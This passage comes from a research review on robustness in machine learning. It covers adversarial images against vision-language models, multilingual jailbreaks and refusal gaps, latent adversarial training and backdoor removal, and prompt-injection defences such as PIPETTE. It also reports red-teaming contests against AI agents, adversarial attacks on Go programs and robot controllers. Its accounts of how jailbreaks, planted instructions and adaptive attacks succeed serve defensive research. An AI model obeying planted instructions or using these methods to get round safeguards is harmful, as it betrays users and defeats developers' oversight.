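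The contrast is less sharp than "significant" suggests. McDonald and colleagues required a p-value below 0.01, and the gains of LLaVA-v1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL would have passed the more common threshold of 0.05. LLaVA-v1.5 gained 6.5 points and FARE-LLaVA 9.5, a difference of six photographs. As a proportion of their starting accuracy, all three LLaVA models gained about 17%. Comparing each model's gains on clean and attacked photographs is more informative. With reasoning, LLaVA-v1.5 gained 12.5 points on clean photographs but only 6.5 on attacked ones, while the two trained models gained just as much on attacked photographs as on clean ones.

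The last test used InternVL 3.5, a 20-billion-parameter model trained to reason at length. Thousands of tokens of reasoning significantly improved its accuracy on attacked photographs only after McDonald and colleagues had adversarially fine-tuned its image encoder. Before the fine-tuning, the model was shown an attacked picture of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. It concluded in its reasoning that the snout was missing, and it answered wrongly. After the fine-tuning, it noted the snout 28 times in its reasoning.

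More initial robustness didn't always mean a larger gain from longer reasoning, however. Some versions of the fine-tuned InternVL were more accurate on attacked photographs with almost no reasoning, but improved less as reasoning got longer. McDonald and colleagues suggest that training had already produced most of the gain that reasoning could have added. Those versions had also lost accuracy on clean photographs.

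### Incidental gains that depend on training

For attacked images, the benefit of reasoning was incidental but depended on trained robustness. The adversarially trained Delta2-LLaVA classified 62% of the attacked photographs correctly even without reasoning, while LLaVA-v1.5, which lacked that training, reached only 44.5% with reasoning. Removing adversarial training also removes part of what reasoning adds, which complicates the counterfactual test. The two contributions can't be added together, and an engineer who measures the benefit of reasoning in a robust model can't assume that a fragile one will get the same benefit.

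The hypothesis can account for most of the text results, even though o1 improved on those tasks without adversarial training. A planted instruction or a misleading example consists of ordinary words that a language model can read correctly, so the model only has to work out whether to obey them. An attacked image, by contrast, can make the model misread the input before any reasoning starts.

Soft tokens fit this hypothesis less well. They don't correspond to words, and one that Zaremba and colleagues examined was relatively far from any real token, yet longer reasoning still helped against soft tokens of limited size. Either resemblance to training data matters less for text, or the rest of the prompt was familiar enough for the model to recover. McDonald and colleagues inferred resemblance from the amount of adversarial training and the size of the attack rather than measuring it directly,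 so their hypothesis doesn't yet predict how far an input can be from the training data before reasoning stops helping.

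## Does robustness training in language models carry over to new attacks?

Howe and colleagues trained text classifiers against attacks, and the classifiers withstood some new attacks but not others. Those classifiers only had to pick a label, but a chat model can fail in many more ways, especially when it works as an agent that reads documents and uses tools. Developers train chat models to refuse users' harmful requests and to ignore instructions planted in the documents they read.

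Refusing can't solve the problem of planted instructions. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the bill in an email, and the email also contains an instruction to send money to a stranger. If the agent refuses to go on, the stranger gets nothing but the bill stays unpaid, and anyone who can send the user an email can stop the agent from working. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, therefore use a training reward of

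$$r = U\,(1-A)$$

where $U$ is 1 if the agent completes the user's task and $A$ is 1 if it carries out the planted instruction. An agent that gives up earns 0, the same as one that obeys the attacker.

In their tests, a filter that discards suspicious documents cut one attack's success rate against the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B from 46.2% to 0.2%. But the agent completed only 16.2% of users' tasks under attack, about half as many as with no defence. After the model had learned to ignore planted text, the attack succeeded 1.4% of the time and the agent completed 58.1% of the tasks.

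### Refusals in other languages and phrasings

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave an early explanation of why refusal training fails on new inputs. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can learn to follow requests in a language or encoded format in which it never learned to refuse. The paper called this mismatched generalization. It also described competing objectives, where training to follow instructions conflicts with training to refuse. Attacks built on these two weaknesses worked on all 32 harmful requests in a set drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests, even though both companies had trained their models on such requests.

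Wei and colleagues argued that scale alone wouldn't fix this. A larger model may even do worse, because it learns more languages and formats that its safety training doesn't cover.

Mismatched generalization still affects some recent models. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten languages common on the web, such as English and Japanese, but only 43.9% in six that are rare there, such as Swahili and Khmer. The drop was much larger for Qwen2.5 (85.6% to 28.8%) than for Gemma 2 (94.5% to 70.3%).

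The models might have failed to recognize the requests as harmful, or recognized them and answered anyway. To find out, Aziz and colleagues looked for a direction in the models' internal activations that marks harmful requests:

$$v=\frac{\mu_H-\mu_N}{\lVert\mu_H-\mu_N\rVert},\qquad s(x)=h(x)^{\top}v$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation in a middle layer at the end of request $x$, and $\mu_H$ and $\mu_N$ are its averages over harmful and harmless requests in the ten common languages. The score $s(x)$ also separated harmful from harmless requests in the rare languages. In most cases, it ranked a harmful request above a harmless one more than 85% of the time. But harmful requests scored lower in the rare languages than in the common ones, so fewer reached the range in which the models refuse. Adding $v$ to the activations restored many refusals.

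So the models' recognition of harm, learned largely from other languages, carried over better than their refusals did. Aziz and colleagues used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language to calibrate a classifier that determines when to add or remove $v$. This increased the difference between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests from about 34 to 54.5 percentage points.

A model that doesn't refuse hasn't always given a harmful answer, though. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) compared English and Somali requests on four open models. For three of them, most of the Somali replies were too incoherent or off-topic to count as either refusing or complying. Some of the missing refusals in Swahili or Khmer may also be incoherent or off-topic replies.

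*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) translated 200 harmful requests into 59 languages and also wrote harmless requests with nearly the same wording. It counted only replies that gave unsafe help. The table gives percentages.

| Model | Unsafe replies, English | Unsafe replies, translated | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
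| GPT-OSS, 20 billion | 0.0 | 0.4 | 31.8 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 6.5 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Olmo 3.1, 32 billion | 0.0 | 13.7 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 13.0 | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| Apertus, 70 billion | 8.5 | 13.0 | 5.3 |

Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS have almost no language gap, although GPT-OSS refuses nearly a third of the harmless requests. That figure may be too high, since human raters agreed that a request was harmless only 65% of the time. An English-only test of Olmo would have found no failures. Llama, by contrast, is least safe in English, which mismatched generalization doesn't explain.

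Rephrasing had less effect than translation, and only on some requests. On a second set of prompts, where the harmful request usually sits inside a longer scenario, paraphrases raised the share of unsafe replies for all seven models, by up to 3.7 percentage points. They had no such effect on the 200 short, direct requests, perhaps because a paraphrase of a direct request mostly repeats it.

Refusal training can carry over to new languages if it covers enough of them. Neuwinger and colleagues trained several models on requests in 44 languages and tested them on different requests in 60. Unsafe replies from a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model fell from 21.5% to 2.9%, and the models improved nearly as much in the languages left out of training. But the Olmo model also refused more harmless requests, up from 2.7% to 19.8%, and its score on a maths test fell from 83.0% to 76.2%.

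Training on common languages alone is less reliable. In *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), such training left Gemma 2 with an attack success rate of 1.2% on one multilingual test, but left Qwen3-8B with 5.9% on that test and 23.4% on another.

### Training on disturbed activations

Developers can't list every future attack the way they can list languages to add to the training data. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) therefore disturbs the model's internal activations during training rather than the text. Very different texts may push the activations in similar directions, so a model trained to resist those pushes could be protected against texts that nobody has written yet. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) explains that the method doesn't need an example of an input that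 causes the failure.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, developed a targeted version. Let $f$ be the part of the model that turns a request $x$ into activations, and $g$ the part that turns activations into a reply. The attacker and the developer then solve

$$\delta^{*}=\arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} L\bigl(g(f(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\bigr),\qquad \min_\theta \sum_x L\bigl(g(f(x)+\delta^{*}),\,y\bigr)$$

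where $\tilde y$ is a harmful reply, $y$ is a refusal, $\theta$ is the model's weights and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the disturbance. The attacker looks for the disturbance that makes the harmful reply most likely, and training teaches the model to refuse despite it. In adversarial training on text, the attacker would change $x$ instead.

One study compared ordinary refusal training with a version that also disturbed the model's activations and the vectors representing the input words. On Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the most effective of six attacks originally succeeded 48.8% of the time, compared with 13.5% after ordinary refusal training and 6.8% after the version with disturbances. Another attack's success rate rose from 8.9% to 14.3% after ordinary refusal training, but fell to 3.3% after the version with disturbances. These rates may all be too high, because the automatic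 grader sometimes counted failed attacks as successes.

On Llama 2, the method matched or beat text-based adversarial training on all but one measure, using less than 1/700 of the computation. Text attacks take a lot of computation to produce because the attacker has to search through combinations of words, whereas activations are numbers that the attacker can adjust directly with gradients.

A stricter test used models with backdoors, which make them behave harmfully when a prompt contains a secret phrase. Sheshadri and colleagues tried to remove the backdoors without knowing the phrases. They scored the models' replies with a reward model that gives safer replies higher scores. With the phrase present, one model scored −12.9 at first, −8.7 after ordinary preference training and 2.7 after the same training with disturbed activations. All five models improved far more with disturbed activations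 than after ordinary training.

This robustness extended to inputs missing from the training data, which is hard to explain if coverage only means similar text. But the developers still had to know roughly what kind of reply to prevent. When the training attacks only pushed the model away from good replies, rather than toward a particular kind of bad one, the resulting protection was about as good against some attacks but much worse against others. Sheshadri and colleagues could still get harmful answers from their most robust model by attacking it manually. The method was hard to tune, and they tested it only on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

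### Variety in the training attacks

Developers who train on attacked text often have another model generate the attacks. The model whose attacks succeed most often seems the natural choice. He et al. compared two attacking models, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which learn by trial and error to write planted instructions. They trained agents on successful attacks collected from 560 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, then tested the agents on 40 new combinations with three held-out attacks.

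The table gives attack success in percent. Rows for held-out attacks show the rate for whichever of the three worked best. Reinforcement learning used the reward $r$ above, while imitation taught the agent to repeat what it had done when there was no attack. The last column shows results for PIPETTE, He and colleagues' own method.

| Model and test | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
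| Qwen3-4B, while collecting attacks | 33.4 | 68.8 | 70.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, held-out, after reinforcement | 27.5 | 47.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, held-out, after imitation | 15.0 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, while collecting attacks | 25.2 | 27.3 | 41.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, held-out, after reinforcement | 25.0 | 27.5 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, held-out, after imitation | 15.0 | 20.0 | 5.0 |

PISmith broke twice as many of Qwen3-4B's training tasks as RL-Hammer, but reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks left the agent much less robust. In 40 test cases, 19 attacks succeeded, compared with 11 after training on RL-Hammer's attacks. PISmith's attacks also gave the worse result in both Llama comparisons. However, 40 cases is a small sample, and the experiment's other three differences were only one or two cases each. The experiment shows that attacks with a higher success rate aren't always better training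 data, but it is weak evidence that they are usually worse.

The explanation from He and colleagues is that an attacker rewarded mainly for success keeps using whatever strategy works. Training on thousands of reworded versions of one strategy may teach the defender to resist only that strategy. RL-Hammer and PISmith both reward variety, but the attacker can earn that reward by rewording the same strategy.

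To measure variety of strategy, they had a language model describe how each successful attack worked and grouped the descriptions into a list of strategies. A grader then rated how well the list explained a new attack, giving a score $E$ between 0 and 1. RL-Hammer's strategies levelled off at about 0.20 on held-out attacks for Qwen3-4B and 0.35 for Llama. PIPETTE gives its attacker an additional reward of

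$$r_{\text{new}} = A\,(1-E)$$

so a successful attack earns almost nothing extra if the list already explains it, and a failed attack earns nothing however original it is. PIPETTE's strategies reached scores of about 0.60 and 0.77 on the same held-out attacks.

This is the coverage view with similarity measured by strategy instead of wording, and it fits the results. But PIPETTE also collected the most attacks and sampled them differently, so variety may not be the only reason for its advantage. He and colleagues didn't check the grader's ratings against human judgement.

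PIPETTE changes the defender's training too. The agent learns to check whether a document contains instructions and whether each planned action serves the user's task. It also gets feedback on each word $y$ that it writes:

$$r(y)=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid\text{told to ignore the planted text})}{\pi(y\mid\text{told to obey it})}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to that word. The score is positive for words that the model would be more likely to write if someone had warned it about the planted instruction. Developers can give this warning in training because they know where the instruction is.

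They then tested complete defences against the stronger of two automated searches, which revised each attack up to 248 times. SecAlign and SecOPD are earlier defences that also train the model to ignore planted text. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Defence | Attack success | User's task done, attacked | User's task done, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | None | 17.5 | 32.5 | 40.2 |
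| | SecAlign | 12.5 | 17.5 | 29.9 |
| | PIPETTE | 2.5 | 30.0 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion | None | 70.0 | 97.5 | 93.8 |
| | SecOPD | 30.0 | 92.5 | 84.5 |
| | PIPETTE | 5.0 | 90.0 | 92.8 |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion | Built-in training | 92.5 | 85.0 | 50.5 |
| | PIPETTE | 10.0 | 82.5 | 49.5 |

Fixed attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time on average against both SecAlign and SecOPD, so most of their failures appeared only when the attacker could revise the attack. GPT-OSS had already been trained to prioritize the user's instructions over text in documents, but the attacker's search still succeeded in 37 of 40 cases. Llama's low attack success rate without a defence may partly reflect limited ability, since an agent that fails most of its user's tasks will probably fail many of the attacker's too.

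PIPETTE's results are strong, but the attacking model had only 4 billion parameters, and a better attacker or more attempts might succeed more often. The training and test tasks also share tools such as email and banking, so the test settings were not entirely new to the agents. Adaptive attacks have broken many reported defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), they raised attack success against two prompt-based defences from about 1% to over 95%. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites a study in which they broke all eight defences.

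### Attacks that people invented afterwards

Public competitions test trained models against people who can try any attack. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a contest in March and April 2025, in which nearly 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attacks on 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 60,000 succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly. Planted instructions worked in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct requests from the user. Ignoring planted instructions may be harder to learn than refusing direct requests, or developers may have trained models less to do it.

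Robustness had little to do with a model's size or ability. GPT-4.5 was about ten times as large as GPT-4o and more capable, but not correspondingly harder to attack. Longer reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust and hardly helped o3-mini.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a later contest that tested only planted instructions. In it, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates aren't comparable with the 2025 rates, which are shares of sessions rather than single attempts.

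Even a 0.5% success rate matters when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently had that chance, an attacker would succeed at least once in 100 attempts about 39% of the time. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted.

In the contest, more capable models were only slightly more robust. The correlation between attack success and scores on a test of hard science questions was −0.31 (p = 0.3). With 13 models, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.55 to reach the usual threshold for significance, so a moderate relationship is still possible. But models with similar science scores could differ in robustness: attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% on Kimi K2. On each of the three Claude models, they succeeded at most 1.3% of the time.

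Dziemian and colleagues conclude that model family and training method matter more to robustness than capability does. This agrees with the large differences between training stages of Tulu 3, but they infer it from differences in robustness that capability does not explain. Developers rarely disclose which attacks they trained on, so outsiders cannot compare a model with and without that training. The one entrant built around a published defence, Meta's SecAlign 70B, was not unusually robust. The organizers kept up to nine successful attacks per model and scenario, for a total of 217 against SecAlign and 44 against Opus 4.5, although SecAlign faced fewer scenarios.

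They then ran the 2,679 attacks they had kept against every model. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never succeeded on Opus 4.5 and succeeded 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same asymmetry appeared in the 2025 contest. A developer who tests a robust model with attacks that worked on weaker ones will therefore greatly underestimate how vulnerable it is.

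Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more basic weaknesses in how models follow instructions. Participants could refine an attack on one model before trying it on another, which may exaggerate how well attacks transfer.

The model ranking has other problems. Participants chose which models and scenarios to attack, and the 50 most active made about 88% of the attempts. Hiding the models' names reduced favouritism, and most models faced a similar number of people, but a few skilled attackers could still have shifted the results. Most models ran with reasoning switched off, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had it on. Each attack ran only once per model, and many successful ones failed when repeated.

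How new the attacks were to each model is also uncertain. Many of the successful attacks used familiar strategies, and a developer may have trained on similar ones. The organizers gave each participating company the successful attacks on its own models, so later versions of those models may have been trained on them.

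## Which kind of robustness holds in control and game-playing systems?

A control policy's mistake can lead to more mistakes, unlike an image classifier's, because each action changes the situation in which the policy must choose the next one. If a walking robot puts a foot down badly, it may start to tilt, and if it rarely tilted in training, its next step may be worse. A policy that detects the tilt in time can correct it. Small risks also add up over a run, so a policy with a 0.1% chance of an unrecoverable mistake at each step fails in 63% of 1,000-step runs.

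Disturbances can also enter in more places: the policy's observations (a sensor that misreads the robot's tilt), the physics (a wet floor or a push) and, in a game, the opponent's behaviour.

### Robustness from an entropy bonus

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to collect reward. Many popular methods add a bonus for entropy, which means for keeping the policy's actions varied, largely because variety helps the policy explore. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved that the bonus can also bring robustness. With the bonus, training maximizes

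$$J(\pi;p,r)=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\,\mathcal{H}_\pi[a_t\mid s_t]\Bigr]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r$ is the reward for action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $T$ is the number of steps. The dynamics $p$ give the probability of each next state, $\mathcal{H}_\pi$ is the entropy of the policy's choice, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. With $\alpha=1$, the result is

$$\min_{\tilde p,\,\tilde r}\ \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t}\tilde r(s_t,a_t)\Bigr]\ \ge\ T\,e^{J(\pi;\,p,\,\bar r)},\qquad \bar r=\frac1T\log r+\mathcal{H}[s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t]$$

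The left side is the total reward when an adversary picks the worst dynamics $\tilde p$ and reward $\tilde r$ from a limited set of changes. Training that raises $J$ on the right therefore raises a lower bound on this worst-case reward.

The guarantee requires the original reward to be positive and training to use the pessimistic reward $\bar r$ instead of $r$. The logarithm in $\bar r$ penalizes very low rewards. Rewards of 0.1 and 1.9 have the same sum as 1 and 1, but their logarithms add up to about −1.7 instead of 0. The other term in $\bar r$ depends on how random the environment is in each state, which an engineer may not know. The set of changes covered by the guarantee also grows with the policy's entropy, so a small entropy bonus guarantees little. Training on the ordinary reward also gives a guarantee, but for a different reward from the one the engineer wrote.

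A related theorem in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) covers changes to the reward alone. For any set of possible rewards, training on a particular reward with the entropy bonus gives the policy with the best worst-case performance. But finding that reward requires solving the robust problem first.

Eysenbach and Levine also tested the idea on a simulated robot arm that had to put a peg in a hole. A search algorithm moved the hole to wherever the policy did worst. Policies trained with and without the bonus almost always coped with small moves. When the hole moved 1.5 or 2 cm, only the policy with the bonus succeeded, and neither succeeded when it moved farther. The policy without the bonus always took the same route to the hole, while the other had learned many routes. In another task, which was disturbed mid-episode, only the policy with the largest bonus withstood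 larger disturbances.

This robustness is incidental if the engineer added the bonus to encourage exploration, and deliberately trained if the engineer enlarged the bonus or switched to $\bar r$ to cope with disturbances.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

A program trained by self-play always faces an opponent trying to beat it, which might make self-play a better source of incidental robustness. An idealized form of self-play converges to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested the robustness of KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained attackers in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights.

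The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without searching ahead, and training it took only 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. After Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing early, a second attacker, trained with 14% of KataGo's training compute, exploited another weakness by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

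Searching further ahead helped KataGo only a little. The second attacker won 97.3% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. The attacker still won 72% when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

Both attackers lost to human amateurs, so they were exploiting specific weaknesses rather than playing better Go. A Go expert on the team learned the ring strategy from the game records and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games. The attacker that used this strategy won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had never played in training. These rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs should win almost no games against such programs.

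### Domain randomization step by step

The first step in domain randomization is choosing which simulated properties to vary. Muratore and colleagues recommend varying only the few that matter for the task, such as terrain and ground contact for walking or gusts of wind for drones, because the work of estimating average performance grows exponentially with the number of properties varied.

The engineer then sets a range for each property. In *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022) warn that a narrow range leaves out conditions the robot may well meet, while a broad one makes the policy too cautious. The problem is worse when an adversary picks the conditions. If a warehouse robot's simulator allows a permanently blocked hallway, the adversary will keep choosing it, and the robot will learn nothing useful.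 Lanier and colleagues therefore penalize the adversary for choosing conditions in which no policy could reach a set reward.

The simulator usually draws new values only at the start of each episode, because changing properties mid-episode can produce unrealistic physics. If stacked cubes suddenly change size, for example, they overlap or lose contact. Some engineers make an exception for random pushes and apply them at every step.

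### Training against a disturbing opponent

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, avoid listing every property that might differ. They treat errors in the simulator as extra forces, since high friction, for example, acts like a force against the foot's movement. A second policy learns to apply the forces that hurt the robot most:

$$\max_{\mu}\ \min_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t,b_t)\Bigr]$$

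where $\mu$ is the robot's policy, which chooses action $a_t$, and $\nu$ is the adversary's policy, which chooses force $b_t$. This is close to the formula for adversarial training on images, with pushes in place of pixel changes. Training alternates between the two players. The robot learns for a number of rounds while the adversary stays fixed, then the adversary learns while the robot stays fixed, and so on. The engineer has to limit the forces, because an adversary that is too strong can always stop the robot from doing its task.

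In simulation, the resulting policies generally coped better with changes in mass and friction than ordinarily trained policies did. Unlike adversarially trained image classifiers, they lost little or no performance when there was no disturbance. The best policy for Half-Cheetah, a flat two-legged runner, scored 5,444, compared with 5,093 after ordinary training. For Hopper, a one-legged jumper, the best policy scored 3,590, compared with 3,614 after ordinary training.

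But a robot may learn to resist only the adversary it trained with. If the adversary always simulates wind from the north, the robot learns to lean north and may fall when the wind drops or comes from the south. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, tested for this by running policies against adversaries from other training runs. Policies trained against one adversary earned high rewards against it but did very badly against those from other runs. Policies trained against three adversaries, with one drawn at random for each episode, did well against all of them.

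The three adversaries might simply have been weaker, so tests on changed physics are a useful check. The table gives the average reward on eight held-out tests that raised the friction of some body parts and lowered that of others. Ant is a four-legged robot.

| Robot | No robustness training | Domain randomization | 1 adversary | 3 adversaries | 5 adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 1,636 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
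| Half-Cheetah | 5,592 | 3,656 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,613 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

Training against three adversaries worked better than training against one on every robot, though by only 2% on Ant. Varied adversaries seem to help here, as they did in training language-model agents to ignore planted instructions. The adversaries could only add to the robot's motor commands, so changed friction was a new kind of disturbance for these policies.

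Domain randomization had an advantage in this test because it varied mass and friction in training. It did best on Hopper and Ant, as the coverage view predicts. But on Half-Cheetah it did much worse than a policy with no robustness training, even across the range of conditions it had trained on (3,864 compared with 5,659). The policy had learned to do well at low friction and did poorly elsewhere. When Vinitsky and colleagues moved the friction range from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5, domain randomization became the most robust method. So including a condition in training doesn't always make a policy robust to it, because the policy may fail to learn to handle it.

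### Pushing a four-legged robot

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, looked for weaknesses in controllers for ANYmal, a four-legged robot weighing about 50 kg. They trained one controller in simulation with random pushes of up to 100 newtons that changed five times a second. They then trained an attacker with the same force limit, and it still made the robot fall. The robot withstood stronger attacks than a version trained without random pushes. But harmful sequences of pushes are rare among random ones, so the robot had probably encountered few in training.

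Ordinary tests can miss such weaknesses completely. For a simpler controller, four standard tests with random or constant pushes caused no falls in 1,000 trials, while a learned attacker made the robot fall every time. Shi and colleagues also gave 100 volunteers with robotics backgrounds five minutes each to topple that robot in simulation with joysticks, and three succeeded.

The most realistic test used a robot controller that had worked in a competition in underground tunnels. The attacker could change the robot's speed commands by up to half a metre per second and its measured orientation by up to 3°. These changes made both the simulated robot and the real one lose their balance on flat ground. With the orientation change limited to 2°, the attack failed on both. On an ordinary indoor walk, the robot's orientation estimate was off by almost 3° at worst, so errors of this size do occur,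 although rarely in such a harmful sequence.

Shi and colleagues then fine-tuned the controller with a 5% chance of facing the learned attacker instead of random disturbances. A newly trained attacker could no longer topple it, even with orientation errors of up to 5°, and the controller still followed speed commands about as well as before. This is better than the results for most adversarially trained image models. But each attacker tends to settle on a single strategy, so when one fails, a different attack could still succeed. In an earlier demonstration, the team trained the simpler controller against pushes towards one side only, and a new attacker toppled it by pushing towards the other.

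### Hardening Go programs

Attempts to harden KataGo worked against known attackers but not against new ones. Its developers started a small share of its self-play games (0.08% at first) from positions in which the ring attack was under way. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two of their own. For one, they trained KataGo and an attacker in turn for nine rounds. For the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the old architecture caused the vulnerability. They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

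| Defence | Attack | Positions KataGo searches per move | Attacker's wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91 |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65 |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56 |
| Nine rounds | Ring, attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42 |
| Nine rounds | Ring, separate attacker | 512 | 81 |
| Nine rounds | Ring, separate attacker | 4,096 | 4 |
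| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78 |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly let the attacker capture two stones, and the rules then stopped KataGo from recapturing. Training that attacker took 6% as much compute as training KataGo. The separate attacker in the table took less than 5%, and the one from the last round took 26%.

The defences made attacks harder. The separate attacker won only 4% of games at 4,096 positions, whereas the original attacker had beaten undefended KataGo almost every time. After nine rounds, the defended program also beat the attackers from earlier rounds in nearly every game, as long as it searched ahead at least a little.

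The new ring attacks differed mainly in the size and shape of the ring and the stones inside it. A human who understands one version can easily deal with the others, but KataGo had to learn them almost one by one. This fits the coverage view, though the coverage was surprisingly narrow for a program with so much experience of Go. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that plays only copies of itself gains little from exploring unusual positions. The nine rounds added little variety because each attacker started from the previous one. The team suggests training against more varied opponents, but did not test this in Go.

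### Robot models that take images and instructions

Newer robot models start from networks trained on large amounts of web images and text. These vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and produce the robot's movements. The broad training data might give them the kind of incidental robustness that CLIP has.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten such models on altered versions of LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. They varied the camera position, the arm's starting pose, the instruction's wording, the lighting, the background, the image noise and the layout of objects. The table gives success rates in percent for four of these alterations. OpenVLA-OFT is a later version of OpenVLA, and its mixed version was trained on all four groups of LIBERO tasks together.

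| Model | Camera | Starting pose | Instruction | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.8 | 3.5 | 23.0 | 28.5 |
| π0 | 13.8 | 6.0 | 58.8 | 68.9 |
| π0-Fast | 65.1 | 21.6 | 61.0 | 68.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 10.4 | 38.7 | 70.5 | 69.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 56.4 | 31.9 | 79.5 | 74.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, mixed | 55.6 | 21.7 | 81.0 | 68.7 |
| The same, fine-tuned on varied scenes | 92.8 | 30.3 | 85.8 | 77.6 |

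On unaltered tasks, π0 succeeded 94.2% of the time and OpenVLA-OFT 97.1%, but web pretraining didn't make them robust to a moved camera or a different starting pose. A camera on the robot's wrist helped much more when the main camera moved, because its view stayed the same. Fei and colleagues credit varied training data for the robustness of π0 and π0-Fast, but π0 did very badly when the camera or starting pose changed, so varied data can't be the whole explanation.

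The high scores on reworded instructions arise partly because the models ignore their instructions, so changes in wording have little effect. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with a blank instruction as with the normal one. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the models often went for the original object.

The last row of the table shows the effect of training for robustness. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned the mixed version on more than 20,000 successful demonstrations in varied scenes, made with the same automated system that produced the test. Success rose by 37 points when the camera was moved, but by only 9 points from a new starting pose.

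Later models improved on the starting pose in other ways. The official rules, described in *DIVA* (2026), allow a model to train only on the standard LIBERO demonstrations. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports that a model trained this way succeeded 96.2% of the time from altered starting poses, but only 60.9% with a moved camera and 58.4% with a changed layout. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) presents a model that represents movements relative to what the robot sees instead of in fixed room coordinates. It scored 66.0% on starting poses and 69.7% on camera changes. So targeted data has worked better for camera changes, while a change of method has worked better for starting poses. The rules exclude training on the test's alterations but allow methods designed for robustness, so these scores don't measure purely incidental robustness.

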